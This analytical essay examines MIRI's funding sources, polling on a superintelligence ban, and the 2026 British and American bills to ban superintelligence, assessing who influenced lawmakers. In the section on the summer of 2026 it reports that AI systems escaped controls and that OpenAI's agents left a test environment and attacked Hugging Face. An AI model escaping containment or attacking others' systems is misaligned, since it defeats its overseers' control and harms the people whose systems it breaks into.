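In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance grantmaking, wrote that people who believe the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly". He thought the lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. Since 2010 he had himself believed that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone would die or lose nearly all their power, though he was less sure once he gave weight to what others thought.

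Muehlhauser also thought public argument could make only a small part of the progress needed. He credited most concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view. They had helped bring about government AI safety institutes, company safety policies and export controls on chips, although writing about AI risk had influenced many of them years earlier. In his view, argument has a limited effect while the evidence is unclear and AI failures have caused few deaths. He wrote this while the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy, before the attacks and escapes of 2026 gave campaigners more examples to cite.

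His examples favour quiet work partly because they are the kind of result quiet work produces. Officials can write a testing standard without public attention, but it is hard to see how two governments could agree to stop their leading companies without it. His view and MIRI's are compatible if they concern different goals.

Coefficient Giving has since done a little public communication itself. In May 2026 it published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld 2026), which one of its deputy directors had written to family and friends. It wanted more people to talk about transformative AI with those close to them. The letter suggests that Coefficient Giving does not object to alarming the public, though a single letter is much less than a campaign.

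### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Coefficient Giving's known large grants to MIRI all came before 2023, under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives the amount of every award below except the first. The 2016 figure is what remains of the $14.7M that MIRI had received by July 2022 after subtracting the other awards.

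| Grant | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| First grant, 2016 | About $0.5M | |
| General support, 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| AI safety retraining | $150,000 | |
| General support, 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| General support, 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

In 2019 MIRI planned to use Open Philanthropy's general support for alignment research, a summer programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. MIRI could spend the money as it liked, but Open Philanthropy was funding a research institute.

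In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the "basic pros and cons" of supporting MIRI much as it had in earlier years. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount of the grant by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy named the committee, not a member of staff, as the grant's investigator. The size of the award therefore reflects the committee's overall view of MIRI, and its members may have disagreed widely. Open Philanthropy increased the award in November 2019.

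Open Philanthropy seems to have made no large general grant to MIRI after the change of strategy. In April 2026, MIRI put Open Philanthropy's lifetime total at $15.9M, about $1.2M more than the grants in the table. The difference could come from small later grants or from matching funds, which MIRI includes in its donors' totals, but it is too small to include another grant the size of the one in 2020. MIRI's tax returns support this, since all of its donors together gave only $1.8M in 2023 and 2024.

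This does not show what Open Philanthropy thinks of the new strategy, because MIRI had ample reserves until late 2025 and may not have asked it for funding.

### Smaller EA sources

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants with money from many EA donors, had given MIRI $788,994 by April 2026. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund is now closing, and a new fund focused mainly on AI will replace it.

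EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund lists advocacy among the work it supports, so in principle it is a better match for MIRI's campaign than Coefficient Giving's published priorities are. But its grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, which MIRI would spend in about two weeks. The fund also prefers new organisations and new projects, so it might fund one of MIRI's experiments but not MIRI as a whole.

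*Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) explains an individual EA donor's decision to put more weight on AI risk and less on animal welfare. The donor saw "a disturbingly high probability" that researchers would not solve alignment before superintelligence arrived, and was most hopeful about advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI development. MIRI had reasoned in nearly the same way a year earlier. Donors with the same EA principles can support a pause or safety research, depending on how hard they think alignment is.

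### What MIRI owes its donors

MIRI's appeal in December 2025 led to an argument on the EA Forum about how donors should judge it. One reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and suggested that for any projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least give the cost, the hours spent and whether they were still running.

A MIRI employee answered that the lack of a full list was due less to secrecy than to MIRI's wish to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying each one. Donors who liked that approach could expect many failures and "the occasional home run". The employee said that donors who wanted to buy a specific product should give MIRI less, and accepted that this probably described most readers of the EA Forum.

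The reader was not satisfied and asked which of MIRI's projects had been major successes and how MIRI knew, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what the record showed about the team's ability to do something new.

Speaking personally, the employee counted the Agent Foundations team and the 2025 book as successes and said the research push had failed by 2021. The employee had also learned that projects need an owner with a clear vision, and thought MIRI was good at estimating how likely projects were to succeed. But the employee could offer outsiders little help in judging future projects, because MIRI planned to try things it had never done.

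MIRI's defence of varied bets is sound but limited. If a donor insists on visible results from every project, staff will choose projects that produce them, and a campaign to change what governments think may show none for years. Coefficient Giving has made similar bets. Berger recalled that in 2019 it gave $250,000 to some students' side project, which became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme's first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

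The MATS example also supports the reader's view. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving could not have known this in 2019, but it can now check how the bet turned out. Most employers similarly review a salaried employee's work each year, even though they don't ask the employee to justify every hour.

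The two successes the employee cited, Agent Foundations and the book, show why the reader wanted a standard for judging success. MIRI's leaders ended their support for Agent Foundations because they no longer expected it to help in time, so it succeeded only if the aim was to produce good ideas. The employee called the book a "slam dunk", but the appeal said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

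MIRI could satisfy much of the request without giving up its freedom. Before starting each large project, it could write down what would count as success and how likely that was, then publish the results a few years later. If it gave ten projects a 10 per cent chance each, donors should expect about one to succeed. Even if its estimates were right, all ten would fail about 35 per cent of the time, but forty failures out of forty would be good evidence that MIRI had overestimated its chances. Publishing the results would also let donors check the employee's claim that MIRI estimates odds well.

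Another commenter thought MIRI needed closer scrutiny than most charities, because the money might otherwise go to the world's poorest people, animals in factory farms or other AI safety groups, and because Yudkowsky had accepted that his preferred policy might increase the risk of war. That risk is a strong reason to examine the policy itself, since a donor could learn little from a complete list of MIRI's outputs about whether an enforced halt would lead to war.

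### What Moskovitz's gift means

The $10M gift of early 2026 came from Moskovitz, who can decide without a committee. MIRI thanked him by name and mentioned neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the foundation through which he and Tuna do much of their giving. The omission was probably deliberate, since MIRI credits other institutions by name. MIRI did not say whether the money came from his own account or through a charitable fund, and it mentioned no conditions. Its announcement does not quote him or give a reason for the gift.

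Coefficient Giving recommends grants that others pay for, and its priorities sometimes differ from those of Good Ventures, its largest source of money. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. In the same discussion, a critic argued that Good Ventures had once accepted almost every recommendation but had since withdrawn from some areas. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that Good Ventures is "not well-positioned to support" certain areas and organisations, and asks other donors to help.

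Nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving's staff recommended the gift, and the organization's published priorities do not include MIRI's main work now. Other EA donors therefore could not take the gift as a sign that professional grantmakers had examined and approved MIRI's plan. One could still read the gift as the return of EA money to MIRI, because the same fortune that paid for most of the earlier grants is again MIRI's largest source of support.

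Another reading is that Moskovitz's views have diverged from those of Coefficient Giving, the institution he finances, which would fit with his giving the money personally. He could want the institution to follow a cautious strategy and still make a riskier bet himself, so the gift doesn't imply a quarrel. A personal gift also spares Coefficient Giving from defending MIRI's demands when it talks to politicians. Or he may simply have wanted to help MIRI grow.

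A third possibility is that people overstated how far MIRI's strategy differs from these funders' priorities. Muehlhauser's defence of loud argument supports this, as do the shared interest in verifying treaties and the good financial reasons for the gap in grants. The argument is persuasive for MIRI's governance research, but less so for its public campaign for a halt, because Coefficient Giving's known AI grants and stated priorities still favour other work.

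The second reading explains the gift best, though the third makes it less surprising than it first seems. A general grant to MIRI from Coefficient Giving would change this assessment, particularly if it covered communication as well as governance research. The gift also fits what the MIRI employee said about the two kinds of donor. MIRI's largest gifts since 2021 have come from individuals, who can back an unusual plan without comparing it with hundreds of others.

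### Holdings in Anthropic

Some critics suspect that EA funders are reluctant to support a halt for financial reasons. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and much of the company's value depends on the more capable models it is expected to build, which a halt would prohibit. Even a donor who meant to give every share to charity would then have less to give, and could sincerely come to prefer policies that let the company continue. Organisations hoping for the donor's money might avoid the subject.

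The concern has grown as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. Smith cites an estimate that this could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Asked about the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it was "definitely not", and that it did not have the same personal stakes in the two companies' rivalry. A grantmaker can still be influenced by donors it hopes to attract.

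There is evidence against a simple version of the charge. Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI by 2019, before Anthropic existed. Muehlhauser posted examples of his colleagues and grantees criticising leading AI companies, although he had to withdraw some because the critics worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. But criticising a company's conduct threatens its value much less than asking governments to stop its main work.

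Holding shares in Anthropic has clearly not stopped Moskovitz or Tallinn from funding a campaign for a halt. Moskovitz's gift is the stronger evidence of this, because his investment should make him oppose such a campaign, whereas Tallinn had already supported MIRI for years and endorsed its book.

The gift is weaker evidence about how such holdings affect the rest of the money. Ten million dollars is about 6 per cent of what Coefficient Giving directed to technical AI safety in 2025, and a bias could influence how the larger sum is spent while still allowing a gift of this size. Moskovitz also made his fortune at Facebook, so a halt to AI development would not wipe out most of it. Anthropic employees who become donors after a share sale may have nearly all their wealth in the company, so what they give to groups like MIRI will be a stronger test of the argument.

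## What evidence there is that the campaign has had an effect

In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said it was too early to judge what the book had achieved. Politicians in Britain and the United States have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence. These bills are closer to what MIRI wants than anything it could have cited in the fundraiser, but they do not establish that governments are moving toward a halt or that MIRI's work led to the bills.

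### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a poll alongside its open letter of October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, 64 per cent agreed with the letter's demand and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The rest, almost a third, gave another answer or none.

The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Someone who expects researchers to make superintelligence safe within five years can agree with this, and so can someone who hopes nobody ever builds it. The demand also leaves out how governments would enforce a ban, so some of the 64 per cent might reject MIRI's draft agreement.

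Senator Bernie Sanders quoted higher numbers in a column for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. According to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the column, he wrote that 91 per cent of Americans think AI needs guardrails, 74 per cent distrust the heads of AI companies, and 73 per cent fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

Support for guardrails is 27 points higher than FLI's figure for a ban. Different samples and dates may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably explains much of it, because "guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a treaty. More people also feared for humanity's survival than backed FLI's ban, so some who take the danger seriously may want a milder policy.

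Small differences in wording matter to specialists too. Dean Ball, who attacked FLI's letter, said he would have stayed silent if it had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition that developers first show superintelligence is safe, because he did not see how existing research could continue under that rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed FLI added the condition to win over people like Ball.

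None of these figures shows that opinion changed. FLI's poll came out about a month after the book, and Sanders's figures come from different questions. To measure a change, a pollster would have had to ask the same question before and after September 2025. MIRI relied on its staff's impression that mainstream reporting on the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that friends and strangers had become more aware of the issue, though the staff's friends are not a typical sample.

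### The October 2025 statement

FLI's letter had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it. The signatories listed first on its page included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, also signed and said policymakers must consider the danger.

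The letter goes further than FLI's letter of March 2023, which proposed a six-month pause, because it sets no date for lifting the ban. But it is also narrower, since the ban would not apply to most AI. Mowshowitz pointed out that many of the letter's loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within a few years, and that if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, would restrict training immediately.

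MIRI did not write the letter. Soares signed it, although he would have worded it differently. Two other signatories, Bannon and Bengio, had endorsed the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, but this is weak evidence that the book led them to sign. Bengio had been warning publicly about extinction since 2023.

### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill written by ControlAI that would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

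Banning only such systems would come too late, because nobody could safely test whether a system met the definition. The draft therefore also covers steps that might lead to such a system. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and, as far as they know, why. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at hacking on their own, manipulating people, acquiring money or designing weapons. Trying to build AI that does AI research largely on its own would be a crime.

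Suppose a company in London trains a model to write better software, and the model also becomes much better at breaking into computer networks. Under ControlAI's draft, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The managers would be guilty if they had ignored that risk or gone ahead when a reasonable person with their knowledge would have stopped. They could go to prison for life, and the company could be fined £18M or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

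Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, but was still considering narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

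Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. But Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which means an individual MP proposed it rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MPs often use them to put pressure on ministers. Later that month, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced that a Plaid Cymru MP would raise the subject in the House of Commons again.

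### The American bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

| | British bill (ControlAI's draft) | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of superintelligence | AI that can overcome the state's main authorities | AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, or can destroy or disempower humanity |
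| Limits on other AI | Precautions against dangerous skills, and a ban on automating AI research | A pause on the most advanced models until a new federal department has set rules |
| Longest prison term | Life | 20 years |
| International aim | Progress toward a worldwide ban | Agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere |

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the American pause would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train or modify such a model during the pause, or release one that was not already public. A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

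MIRI's draft agreement would ban new training runs at a tenth of that size, so it would forbid another model like DeepSeek's V3, which the American bill would allow. The American pause would also end once the new department had enough staff and had written its rules, which could happen long before anyone solved alignment. But the sponsors want to ban superintelligence permanently, whereas MIRI would allow it once someone could build it safely.

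The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November both versions were still in committee. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reported that Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wanted her party to take up the ban from its first day in control. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January. Even if it passed, President Trump could veto it.

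### What governments chose instead

The day before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* noted that he seemed unaware of the word's specific meaning, since he proposed it as a better name for all artificial intelligence. His policy is clearer from an executive order that, according to The Standard, rules out mandatory licences for new models but includes some measures against national security risks.

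Later in September, the White House reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Companies can ignore the accord, so it does not force any of them to halt AI development. Diplomats could use the dialogue to propose a halt, but the dialogue does not commit either country to one.

Members of Congress from both parties have put more effort into oversight than into a ban. On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Lieu also wanted the federal government to have clear authority to order a shutdown. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government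 intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

The Kill Switch Act resembles MIRI's off switch but is narrower. A government could use it to shut down a model that was already behaving dangerously, but not to stop companies around the world from training another.

Burnham has said more than Trump about losing control of AI. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement and that countries must "draw a line in the sand". In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed four guardrails, including the ability to step in when AI goes wrong and independent checks on developers. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reported that he hopes other countries will agree to these guardrails at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

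Burnham's principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. MIRI argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so in its view the principle already requires a halt. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion, and his guardrails would allow companies to keep building more capable models as long as outsiders could check them. His government had also recently rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

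Policymakers have begun to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. A ban once had almost no support, and two bills now back one, though they are unlikely to pass.

### Who persuaded the lawmakers

MIRI's most direct evidence of influence is the statement in its December 2025 appeal that several members of Congress had said the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking". MIRI also found its conversations with policymakers more productive than a year earlier, and heard that officials and think tanks considered its governance research useful.

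MIRI did not name the members or explain what they had come to think. A member who now believes that AI could kill everyone and one who now wants more testing could have said the same thing. The statement would be much stronger evidence if MIRI could connect it to something a member did afterward.

Sanders is the politician the campaign is most likely to have influenced. Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed him by March 2026. On 29 April, he held a public discussion at the Capitol on AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and five months later he introduced his bill. But he was also hearing from people outside MIRI. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) lists Max Tegmark, FLI's president, among the speakers in April. Sanders chose Tegmark again for a private Senate briefing in September, along with Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated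 the attack on the AI model host Hugging Face. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) mentions nobody from MIRI.

ControlAI has a better claim to credit for both bills. It wrote Sobel's and, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!*, advised on the American one. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined the parliamentarians who support ControlAI's campaign. He had also worked with ControlAI on an earlier proposal to let a minister shut down British data centres in an emergency, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

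Other British politicians credit other sources. The MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI and the writer of *Driven to Extinction*, a different book about superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. A month later, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. In a formal question to the government, he quoted a warning about uncontrolled AI from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

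MIRI could still have influenced these people indirectly. It spent two decades developing the argument that ControlAI now takes to politicians, and a lawmaker who hears it from ControlAI may never learn where it came from. The lack of public credit is therefore only weak evidence that MIRI had no influence. But much of any such influence would come from Yudkowsky's earlier writing, which MIRI published before it had a communications campaign, so it would not show that the money MIRI has spent on the campaign since 2023 made a difference.

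### The summer of 2026

The sponsors of the American bill mostly gave a different reason for acting. Sanders's office told reporters that the law was necessary because systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently escaped controls or broken into other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Casar said in an interview that there was news of this kind "almost every few days" (Grabien, *Dem Rep. Casar*). Lieu and Moran also introduced their bill because of what OpenAI had admitted, according to a news report republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026).

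The incidents explain the timing of the bills well, but not the choice of remedy. After the same attack, Lieu and Moran proposed a kill switch, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted audits, and Sanders and Casar wanted a ban. An attack by escaped agents is at least as good a reason for better containment as for an international ban. A lawmaker would see a ban as the right response only if they had already heard the argument that more capable systems will be impossible to contain.

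ControlAI had been making that argument to lawmakers since November 2024, so a draft bill was available when the news made politicians want to act. MIRI had a draft international agreement ready, but national legislators need a bill for their own country.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came too late to have prompted either bill. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, wrote that the British lawmakers published their letter three days after Coxon's warning. The letter is dated 11 September, so the warning came on 8 September, the day Sobel introduced his bill and five days after Sanders announced his. Miotti credits Coxon with alerting lawmakers around the world. Coxon may well have drawn attention to the letter and persuaded some people to sign it, although ControlAI already had a list of more than 125 supporters to ask.

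The employees who asked Washington for tools to pace AI development probably helped the milder proposals more than the stricter ones. Their request made it easier for a politician to support a slowdown without calling the whole industry reckless. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind shortly before he announced his guardrails, which are closer to pacing than to a halt. But a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind went further and publicly endorsed Sanders's bill.

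Some lawmakers were worried about AI before these events, which counts against the idea that one book or one cyberattack changed everything. In mid-2025, before the book came out, a congressman at a House hearing showed a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army, according to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. In April 2026, Republican Eli Crane asked a panel whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an article on Rep. Min's website.

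The incidents best explain why the bills came in September 2026, and ControlAI's work best explains why they propose a ban. MIRI probably helped make some people receptive, possibly including Sanders, but the public evidence does not show that either bill would be different if MIRI had kept to research.

### How MIRI could find out

MIRI could test some of this by comparing New York, where it has outdoor advertisements, with a similar city that doesn't have them. A pollster could ask people in both cities whether they support a ban, before and after the advertisements run. If support rose by four points in New York and three in the other city, the advertisements would account for about one point and the news for the rest. The pollster would need large samples, because ordinary polls have a margin of error of several points.

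Briefings are harder to test. MIRI could list 60 congressional offices it has never approached, choose 30 at random to brief first, and see which members sponsor a bill over the next six months. Suppose six of the briefed members and two of the others did so. Even if the briefings had no effect, a gap at least that large in MIRI's favour would occur by chance about one time in eight. If ten of the briefed members sponsored a bill instead of six, such a gap would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. So MIRI could detect a large effect this way but would probably miss a small one.

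It would be cheaper for someone outside MIRI to interview the sponsors and their staff. The interviewer should first ask what changed their minds, without mentioning any organisation, and then ask about the book. If a member brings up MIRI unprompted, that is much better evidence of the campaign's effect than polite agreement that the book was valuable.

### Distraction and backlash

A campaign can also have unintended effects. The critic who answered Miotti in Persuasion worried that talk of extinction would crowd out practical regulation, and that restricting AI could deprive people of tools against real threats, such as new viruses and asteroid strikes. He writes that an AI-engineered virus is a danger, but that the same AI might help design a vaccine against it.

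The worry that superintelligence will crowd out other AI issues is reasonable, because an MP who uses a rare chance to introduce a bill on superintelligence cannot use it for one on biased hiring software. But other AI issues have not disappeared from politics. In the same weeks as Sobel's bill, a parliamentary committee called for a law to deal with AI's threats to human rights. In the United States, Landes reported that about 33 local measures restricting data centres passed in November, mainly because voters worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Campaigners also sometimes raise both kinds of harm together. At Sanders's discussion in April, Tegmark talked about a boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

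Supporters of a ban have also worked for weaker measures. Congressman Ted Lieu's office, for example, lists ControlAI among the groups that back the Kill Switch Act.

The risk of a backlash is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz, who supports FLI's 2025 letter, thinks its 2023 letter did lasting harm because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted an immediate pause. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the 2025 letter a "Stop AI" letter, although it asked only for a ban on superintelligence.

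Mowshowitz argues that some opponents threaten to turn AI safety into a partisan fight whatever its supporters say, and that keeping quiet would reward the threat. This is a good reason to state the danger honestly, but campaigners can still choose their allies carefully. FLI did so by recruiting people as far apart politically as Bannon and Rice, and the British letter has signatories from several parties.

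The proposed American ban has narrower political support. Sanders and Casar are leading progressives, and Ansari wants Democrats to make the ban a priority. If voters come to see a halt as a Democratic cause, Republicans such as Crane, who has asked whether the AI race could destroy humanity, will find it harder to support. Trump opposed strict regulation of AI before anyone introduced a bill for a ban, so his promise to encourage superintelligence is not clear evidence that a partisan backlash has begun.
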